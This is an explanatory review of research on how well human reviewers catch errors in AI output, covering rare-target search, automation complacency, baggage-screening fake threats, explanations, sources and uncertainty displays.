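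Detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as on how often targets appear overall. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed searches for 78 kinds of illegal item in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who is good at catching common errors such as dead links could still miss the one claim in a thousand with dollars and euros mixed up.

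### Attempted cures

In 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare ones. This also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list other remedies that failed. Showing people which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Recording them on video improved detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets.

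Researchers did eliminate the effect by asking which item most resembled a target instead of whether a target was present. Airport screeners could not work this way, because they would pick out something in every bag. The effect came back when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was actually a target.

The first question seems better suited to a report. A reviewer with ten minutes has to choose a few claims anyway, so asking which five look most doubtful would not create extra false alarms. The reviewer would still have to decide whether each of the five was wrong, and the effect could return at that step.

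Misleading people about their performance can also work. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. Reviewers would probably stop trusting an employer who did this once they found out.

### Automation that rarely fails

Participants in these experiments searched unaided, whereas a reviewer of AI output checks work that a machine has already done, often with other tasks waiting. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied a situation closer to the reviewer's. In four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

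The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught far fewer of the system's failures than those with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very well whether or not reliability varied. This suggests that complacency depends on competing demands for attention, which most people who supervise an AI agent have.

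Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that both experts and beginners become complacent, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. This is discouraging for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which calls for overseers to remain aware of that bias.

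Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why jobs that involve monitoring automation are badly designed. An employer installs an automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The operator must also take over when it fails, using skills they no longer practise. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's finding that people cannot monitor a display effectively for much more than half an hour when little happens on it.

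Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same ironies apply to AI agents, although some of their evidence comes from developers' own accounts. They add that people who learn a task with an AI may never acquire the skill themselves. Bainbridge's operators had often run the plant by hand before it was automated, but someone who has always used an agent for literature searches has no such experience.

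### How people respond to false alarms

Alarms could relieve operators of constant watching, but only if operators respond to them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) varied the share of alarms that were true and counted how often people responded. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to that share, and the others responded to all alarms or to none.

Suppose a reviewer treats the two automated checkers from the earlier example this way. The first raises six warnings, three of them true, so the reviewer looks at half the warnings and finds 1.5 errors on average. The second raises 21 warnings, also with three true ones, so the reviewer looks at one in seven and finds 0.4 errors on average. Both checkers catch 75% of the errors, but the reviewer finds 3.5 times as many errors with the first.

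Matching is also inefficient. If all warnings from one checker look equally credible, the break-even precision of 21% calculated earlier means the reviewer should look at everything the first checker flags and nothing the second one flags. Security analysts face an extreme version of this problem. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, they sift through large numbers of network traffic alerts, most of them false. Doctors override many of the alerts that medical software shows them.

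### Fake threats in airport baggage scans

Because real weapons are rare, many airports add fake ones to the X-ray scans that screeners check. In *threat image projection*, software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. The software has to match the image's colour, brightness and edge processing to those of the surrounding items. When the screener reports the threat, the software displays a message that it was fictional.

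Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that inserting fake threats into X-ray images of baggage makes threats more frequent and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never receive. The system also records how many fakes each screener catches. At many European airports, a screener who falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

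The clearest evidence that such fakes improve detection comes from experiments in which people searched for letters on a screen. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding displays with a known target and feedback raised detection in the ordinary displays without raising false alarms. In a later version with eye tracking, 32 students looked for either a T or an O, and the added displays raised their detection rate from 68% to 76%.

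However, when every extra display contained a T, students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that they inspected about as many letters as before but looked first at those resembling the target they had seen most often in the extra displays, which may explain the difference. A final experiment suggests that the extra displays help by making targets seem more common, not by providing feedback.

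Airports need fakes that look real, but Riz à Porta and colleagues found that many do not. They had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. About a third had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fakes on average, which may overstate how well they find weapons that someone has tried to hide. Screeners may also learn to look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon.

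The method also takes time. In the first letter experiment, students viewed 50 extra displays for every 250 ordinary ones, each followed by three seconds of feedback. They also took about 8% longer to decide correctly that an ordinary display had no target. Projection does not add bags to the queue, so the added time at an airport will differ. Neither study measured that time or tested whether projection helps screeners find real weapons. Adding a second reviewer may be just as good a use of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

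### From images to text, code and logs

In Mackworth's clock test, participants had one chance to see each skip. A report or a proposed code change, like the medical scans discussed in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so the clock test applies most directly to someone watching an agent work in real time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when ordinary events go by faster, even if the share of signals stays the same, so slowing down a log or combining its routine entries might help.

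The half-hour limit may not hold for harder work. In some experiments with six to 36 sources of signals, performance barely declined over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, watching just three displays made the decline worse. Moderate mental effort seems to keep people alert, but too much seems to bring the decline back. Code reviewers may therefore not fade on the same schedule as people watching a clock.

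Permission prompts are more like Fleck and Mitroff's fast searches. Users answer them quickly, nearly always in the same way, and in records from working systems they catch fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on. Some approvals may be slips that the user notices a second later. A short delay before the agent acts, with a cancel button, would give users time to correct these slips.

Evidence is mixed on whether taking longer over each item protects experts from missing rare targets. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study in which the rarity of disease had no significant effect on their accuracy. However, Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes researchers adding 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to a Boston clinic's normal work, one or two a week. Becker and colleagues cite research by the same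 team as evidence that trained radiologists are also prone to missing targets when they are rare.

The biggest difference between the search experiments and reviewing AI output is that a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. To find the error, a reviewer may have to open the source, understand it and notice that it does not support the claim. The search experiments mainly help predict whether a reviewer will look in the right place for long enough. They provide little evidence about whether the reviewer will reason correctly about the right passage after opening it.

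Seeded errors may still help reviewers of text by keeping them from concluding that nothing is ever wrong. But the results with Ts and Os suggest that seeding only one kind of error, such as invented citations, would do little to help reviewers catch other kinds, such as conclusions that go beyond the evidence. So if an employer reuses the AI's past mistakes, as Yin and colleagues suggest, it should include several kinds. Whoever seeds the errors must also remove them afterwards, or they will end up in the finished report.

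The low-prevalence effect also suggests that reviewers could miss a much larger share of errors in daily use than in a test with many seeded errors, such as the one by Huang and colleagues.

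## Experiments on whether explanations help people reject wrong AI advice

An explanation might expose an error that the answer alone would not. The reviewer can decide whether to accept the answer by checking the reasons for it, without redoing the work.

In early experiments, people who received AI advice with explanations made better decisions than people working alone. However, the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants, so they could improve simply by agreeing with it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

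### When people and AI are about equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiments with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. Some judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, others did the same with 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 logic questions like those on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Participants learned after every item whether they had been right. Those who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by always agreeing with the AI.

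Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer for reviews, and arguments of one or two sentences for logic questions. Some versions also supported the second most likely answer, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also more accurate than the AI alone, and 88% of the time when they saw highlighted words as well. On all three tasks, people with AI assistance were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. Highlights chosen by a person did no better than those chosen by software, although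 participants rated the person's highlights as more useful.

For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer led people to accept it more often, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found the AI's mistakes on those reviews easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less.

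This damage shows less in overall accuracy when the AI is more reliable. When 84% of the advice is right, accepting one percentage point more of the right advice cancels out a fall of about five points in the catch rate. If 98% were right, it would cancel out a fall of 49 points.

Adding the case against the AI's answer when its confidence was low made people agree with the AI less often but did not significantly improve their final accuracy, possibly because someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. Few participants seem to have used explanations for checking. In a sample of their comments, 29 mentioned using the highlights to read faster and 17 mentioned using explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

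### Making people think before they accept

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without studying its content. They tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that interrupt quick acceptance to make people think. In the first, participants decided before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

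For each photo of a meal, the 199 participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. The explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and described the suggested replacements, so a careful participant could have compared the list with the photo and noticed what was missing.

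| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best complete swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing cut acceptance of the wrong ingredient by a quarter, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. For the complete swap, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which may be due to chance. Forcing also seems to have made people follow good advice less often. When the AI was right, the share of people picking the right ingredient fell from about 72% to 67%, as inferred from the figures. None of the three designs did significantly better than the others, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a short wait.

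Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than explanations shown at once (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant. Participants who gave higher ratings for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its review screen by user satisfaction could easily pick a bad one.

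The benefits also depended on how much people enjoy mental effort, a trait called *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best swaps from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait and from 3% to 6% among people low in it, though the сsmaller increase was not statistically significant. But both groups got much better at picking the ingredient to remove.

Forcing uses a lot of a reviewer's limited time. A 30-second wait for each of 40 claims adds up to 20 minutes, twice the effort budget in the earlier example. Deciding first would take even longer, because the reviewer would have to research each claim. These designs make more sense for a few high-stakes decisions than for a whole report.

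### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it more effortful to simply accept the AI's answer. They instead tried to make wrong answers easier to spot. Their participants had to find the correct one of four exits from a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and participants received no feedback during the main part of each experiment. In some conditions, they also saw the route the AI had supposedly taken, which passed through a wall whenever its suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

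The first experiment varied the difficulty of the task by using mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Half of the 340 participants saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and the other half saw only the suggested exit. Without the route, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted a benefit in medium ones. In the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

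Next, the researchers made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted line with written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". The directions described the same route, but participants had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, in both medium and large mazes, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

A smaller exploratory experiment made the AI's errors more obvious. In one version the line stopped when it reached a wall, and in another it turned blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw it, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate of accepting wrong exits could still be several percent.

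In another experiment, 114 people earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Higher pay led them to accept fewer wrong suggestions and, as before, so did highlighting the route.

The last experiment measured how much people valued an explanation. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze without an explanation for 100 credits and solving a maze with an explanation for fewer credits. The smaller offer changed after each choice. People would give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

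These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the explanation contained a visible fault whenever the AI was wrong. An agent that misreads a paper can give an explanation for its claim that has no visible fault.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a human-AI team outperform either the person or the AI alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, the paper considers an accurate description of how the AI reached its answer much less important.

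They support this with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five of the tasks, the explanations let people check the AI's advice, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the team also did better than either alone without explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They also count a study of quiz questions among the five successes, although Bansal and colleagues, who included Weld, had listed what appears to be the same study among those where people working with the AI did not beat the AI alone. The results from the medium mazes also suggest that being able to verify an answer isn't enough, because people could check the highlighted route, yet it did not clearly reduce overreliance.

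An explanation can also let a reader confirm a right answer without letting them rule out a wrong one. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit and draws one. The reader can confirm the answer by following the line, but if the line crosses a wall, the answer could still be right because there may be another route. Participants in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues never had this problem, because a crossed wall always meant that the AI's exit was wrong.

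If the maze has no route from start to exit, an explanation can't highlight one. A designer could instead highlight the unbroken wall that separates the two, but many negative answers can't be shown in a similar way. For example, if a literature report claims that nobody has reported a finding, no quotation can confirm it, though one could confirm that somebody had.

The same explanation can be useless for a different question. If the AI has to pick which of three exits has the shortest route, showing the route to one exit tells the reader little about the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would help. It probably would, although the reader would still have to trust that each route shown was the shortest to its exit.

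Their thesis fits quoted sources well. A highlighted sentence from a trusted biography is enough to check an AI's answer about where Albert Einstein was born. Highlighting is much less useful for judging whether a film review is positive, because the AI can highlight real praise for the special effects in a review that later calls the film terrible. Even for factual claims, a quotation verifies the answer only if the source is reliable and the surrounding text doesn't change what the quotation means.

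Fok and Weld compare the maze to the problem of colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a solution may take a very long time, but checking one only requires looking at each connection. A mathematical proof comes close to the ideal, but a long one takes time and expertise to check unless software can do it, and a mistake in the proof does not show that the theorem is false.

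A feature-weight chart, which shows how strongly each input pushed the AI towards its answer, does much worse. It might show that a defendant's age contributed heavily to a prediction of reoffending, but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Such explanations can reveal that the AI had a bad reason for its answer, such as a lung cancer classifier relying on a mark outside the lung. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

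A fluent rationale can be written for almost any answer. For the logic questions in the study by Bansal and colleagues, one researcher wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same tone as those for the right ones. To find the flaw, participants had to work through the logic, which was the original task. A rationale is easier to check if it contains facts that the reader can compare with the answer.

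### Explanations and sources from language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both rationales and sources. They asked 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them responses from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, including those for wrong answers. The sources were links to real, relevant web pages, obtained from the AI search engine Perplexity.

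| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Expected accuracy if 10% of answers were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 74% |

The last column follows from the other two, assuming people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI. People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the questions were ones that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

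As in the earlier experiments, explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources gave the best expected accuracy at a 10% error rate, but it also made people accept more wrong answers. At that rate, sources alone would be better if accepting a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

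Most participants didn't open any of the sources. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one were right 37% of the time and gave the AI's wrong answer the other 63%, while those who opened none were right 24% of the time. People chose whether to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Across all questions with sources, participants spent about twice as long when they opened one.

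Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one supported the answer that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Software that highlights contradictions might therefore help, but 70% is very high for errors that readers could find from the explanation alone. The study could not test whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers, because none of the explanations for right answers contained any.

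*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined how people judge flawed chains of reasoning. People's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the AI's conclusion, and those with more trust found fewer of the flaws. Participants were also poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because they filled them in themselves. These are correlations, but they suggest that showing more reasoning won't help much when the reviewer already finds the conclusion plausible.

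### What the meta-analyses compare

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations above people alone.

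The first result does not show that AI made people worse, although it is easy to misread that way. The paper's own discussion describes the combinations as "worse than either the human alone or the AI alone", and a 2026 follow-up by the same researchers uses similar wording. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the comparison correctly and adds that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect.

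Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This matches the overall pattern, in which the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A possible reason is that people who are good at a task also know better when to reject advice.

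Explanations made no significant difference to these results. But that average combines very different kinds of explanation, from feature weights to highlighted routes, so it does not refute Fok and Weld. It does suggest that adding an explanation without regard to its kind is unlikely to help much.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies did not measure how the AI performed alone.

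This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the analysis was exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ from those without in other ways. People will also outperform those working alone if they more often follow an AI that is more accurate than they are, even if they catch no more of its mistakes. The newer evidence therefore doesn't show that explanations help people reject wrong advice, although the results for sources are encouraging.

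Feedback may matter more than these averages suggest. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the right answers. When participants got explanations but no feedback, humans and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. When participants got both, the combination scored 0.30 above the better of the two, but the uncertainty interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Bansal and colleagues gave every participant feedback, and explanations still didn't improve performance beyond showing the AI's answer and confidence.

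The AI in these experiments was often wrong, so people had many chances to learn when to doubt it. When errors are rare, feedback could backfire, as it did in the visual search experiments.

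## Experiments on showing people how uncertain the AI is

A confidence figure is much quicker to read than an explanation. If one claim is marked as 95% certain and another as 60%, a reviewer with ten minutes can check the second one first. This helps only if true claims tend to get higher figures than false ones and the reviewer acts on the figures.

### Where the figures come from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The most direct measure of confidence uses the probabilities of the tokens in the finished text. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, calculate the uncertainty of a word as

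1 − exp(average of log p over the word's tokens).

For a word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.71, or 29%.

Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, and a true statement can be worded unpredictably. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give the example of naming a new variable in a program. Many names would do, so each has a low probability although none is a mistake. A false statement can also be very predictable if the model has learned a common misconception.

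Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers agree in meaning. If seven of ten answers give the same date, the confidence is 70%. Differences in wording no longer matter, but producing ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as producing one, and the method misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

The developer can also prompt the model to state its confidence in an answer. This works even when the model's provider keeps token probabilities private. However, the reply is just more generated text, and models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

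None of these methods compares the claim with a source. Developers can make the scores more accurate by training a second model on claims that someone has checked, but a false claim will still get a high score if it produces the same signals as a true one.

### Hedges in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested verbal hedges on 404 people, who answered eight yes/no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of those answers were wrong. Some participants saw some answers that began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". They agreed with the AI 75% of the time, compared with 81% for people who saw no hedges, and answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64%. Impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but" had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

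People without any AI were right 74% of the time, so the first-person hedges roughly offset the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system, so a company might remove them to please its users, even though the version with them worked best.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an AI's answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but few writers would expect a gap this large between "pretty" and "quite". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in an answer also depended on the length of the explanation,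 so a hedge may have less effect in a long answer than in a short one.

### Highlighting code that may need changes

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues compared two ways of highlighting uncertain code. Their 30 participants, all employees of a large technology company, each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on the least probable tokens, and one had highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to edit. The researchers found the likely edits by asking other programmers to fix the same code and recording what they changed.

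| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely-edit highlights than with low-probability ones, but the differences in tests passed may be due to chance. Low-probability highlights had no measurable benefit over plain code. In one program where the main mistake was an extra "0", the only likely-edit highlight was on the "0", while the low-probability highlights were on correct words such as "if" and "return" and not on the mistake.

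Both methods highlighted almost the same amount of code, so the difference came from where the highlights fell. But the likely-edit highlights drew on corrections people had already made to that exact code, which no real tool would have. The experiment therefore shows how much good highlights could help, but not that software can produce them.

Later work has tried to close that gap. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) compares faulty programs with minimally repaired versions to learn which lines and tokens need changing. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes finding the faulty lines as substantially harder than judging whether the whole program is correct. *HiLDe* (2025) keeps the probability highlights but lets programmers act on a marked token by opening a list of alternatives, although they still have to recognise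 which one is right.

### One number, a diagram or shaded words

Villavicencio and colleagues studied how finely an interface should divide up the AI's uncertainty. They analyzed results from 192 people, 48 for each of four versions of a screen. Nearly all had university degrees, and none had medical jobs. Everyone saw the same eight answers to yes/no medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had written the answers in advance, and four were wrong. Participants could open the linked sources or search the web before giving their own answers.

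One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a percentage for the whole answer, shown as a red bar. The third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and could adjust how uncertain a word had to be to be shaded.

| | None | Per answer | Per step | Per word |
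|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73%* |
| Agreed when it was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final answer correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Said they used the AI's answer | 68% | 65% | 74%* | 64% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

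Asterisks mark significant differences from the group that saw no uncertainty display. The researchers did not individually test the differences in the two rows that split agreement by whether the AI was right, but they found no significant evidence that any display changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. No display improved accuracy or speed.

This is surprising for the per-answer version, because its uncertainty figures were fairly informative. They were 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. Rejecting every answer above 54% would have caught three of the four errors and kept those three right answers. That cut-off is easy to choose in hindsight, but people who saw the figures still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

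Participants may not have known what the percentage meant. If an answer to a yes/no question has an 87% chance of being wrong, the reader should choose the opposite answer. But it is odd for an AI to give an answer it rates so poorly, and several participants complained that they couldn't tell where the figures came from. A label such as "Probably wrong: check before using" might have worked better than a bar labelled "uncertainty", but the study did not test one.

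Shading words raised agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, whether the AI was right or wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people. A wrong answer can consist mostly of predictable words, which are left unshaded, and a reader may take those words as approved. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

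As with explanations, this harm would not show up in the overall score if the AI were more accurate. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 84% with shaded words and 79% with no uncertainty shown.

The step-by-step diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers think people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. A set of arguments for and against a claim can look like a review somebody has already done. One participant did not verify answers because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

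The searches that people skipped when they saw the diagram may have been the less useful ones, although Villavicencio and colleagues treat the drop in searches as a risk. People who saw the diagram did a search for about 34% of the wrong answers and only 16% of the right ones, while the group that wasn't shown uncertainty did so for about 34% of all answers. The diagram may therefore have helped people decide when to search, but it saved no measurable time, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as the other group did.

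It is also unclear whether the level of detail caused any of these effects, because each version used a different estimate and a different display. The word-level figures came from token probabilities, while the others came from asking the model. The diagram also reorganised the answer and could include arguments against it. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences as realistic, since each level of detail normally calls for its own method. That makes the study useful for comparing three typical products. Researchers would need to show the same estimates at different levels of detail to isolate the effect of detail.

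The questions were also hard for people without medical training. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. Uncertainty displays could be more helpful to reviewers who can resolve a doubt once they notice it.

### Turning uncertain passages into a list

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns uncertainty into a list of things to inspect, with the most doubtful at the top. An item can be a word, a sentence, a longer passage or a possible conflict between two statements. Selecting one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it, such as looking up a particular fact on Wikipedia.

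The 18 participants, aged 18 to 26, each reviewed two texts written by a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They could make only five checks per text before passing it to an imaginary teammate. They reviewed one text with U-Lens and the other with a simpler screen that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both screens used the same scoring model, trained on checked claims.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
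|---|---|---|
| Total time per text | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Time to carry out and record a check | 3.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Checks spent on correct material, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Judgments that were right | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in judgments. Participants also found U-Lens less mentally demanding. The figures imply that they correctly identified at least 3.5 errors per text with U-Lens and at most 3.1 with sentence labels. But with only 18 people and two texts each, the size of the gain is very uncertain. A reviewer with ten minutes for a whole report could not use U-Lens this way, since five checks took more than 20 minutes.

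The scores behind the list were fairly weak. In a separate test, the scoring model ranked a random error above a random correct item 73% of the time, and only 65% of the time for whole sentences, where guessing would achieve 50%. The scores alone seem unlikely to explain why 97% of people's checks were on real errors. The explanations on the cards and the finer targets may also have helped people choose, but the experiment compared complete screens, so it cannot separate these effects.

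Thirteen participants said U-Lens pointed out details they would normally have assumed were correct. Six worried that the list broke up their reading or drew attention away from everything else. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The study measured wasted checks but did not report how many errors people missed outside the list.

### When the AI is confident and wrong

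Suppose a report contains 100 claims, ten of them wrong, and the screen highlights the claims the AI is least confident about. Four of the wrong claims are highlighted, but the other six are not because the AI is confident about them. The reviewer has time to check 20 claims and recognises every error among those 20.

| Claims highlighted | Wrong claims among them | Share wrong | Errors found in 20 checks |
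|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% overall | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 4 |
| 40 | 4 | 10% | 2 |
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 1.6 |

With 20 highlights, the reviewer finds twice as many errors as by checking at random. With 40, the highlights make no difference, and with 50, the reviewer finds fewer errors than by checking at random. In general, highlights help only if they cover a larger share of the errors than of the claims. When the AI is confident in most of its errors, a designer who adds more highlights to be safe can easily add so many that they stop helping.

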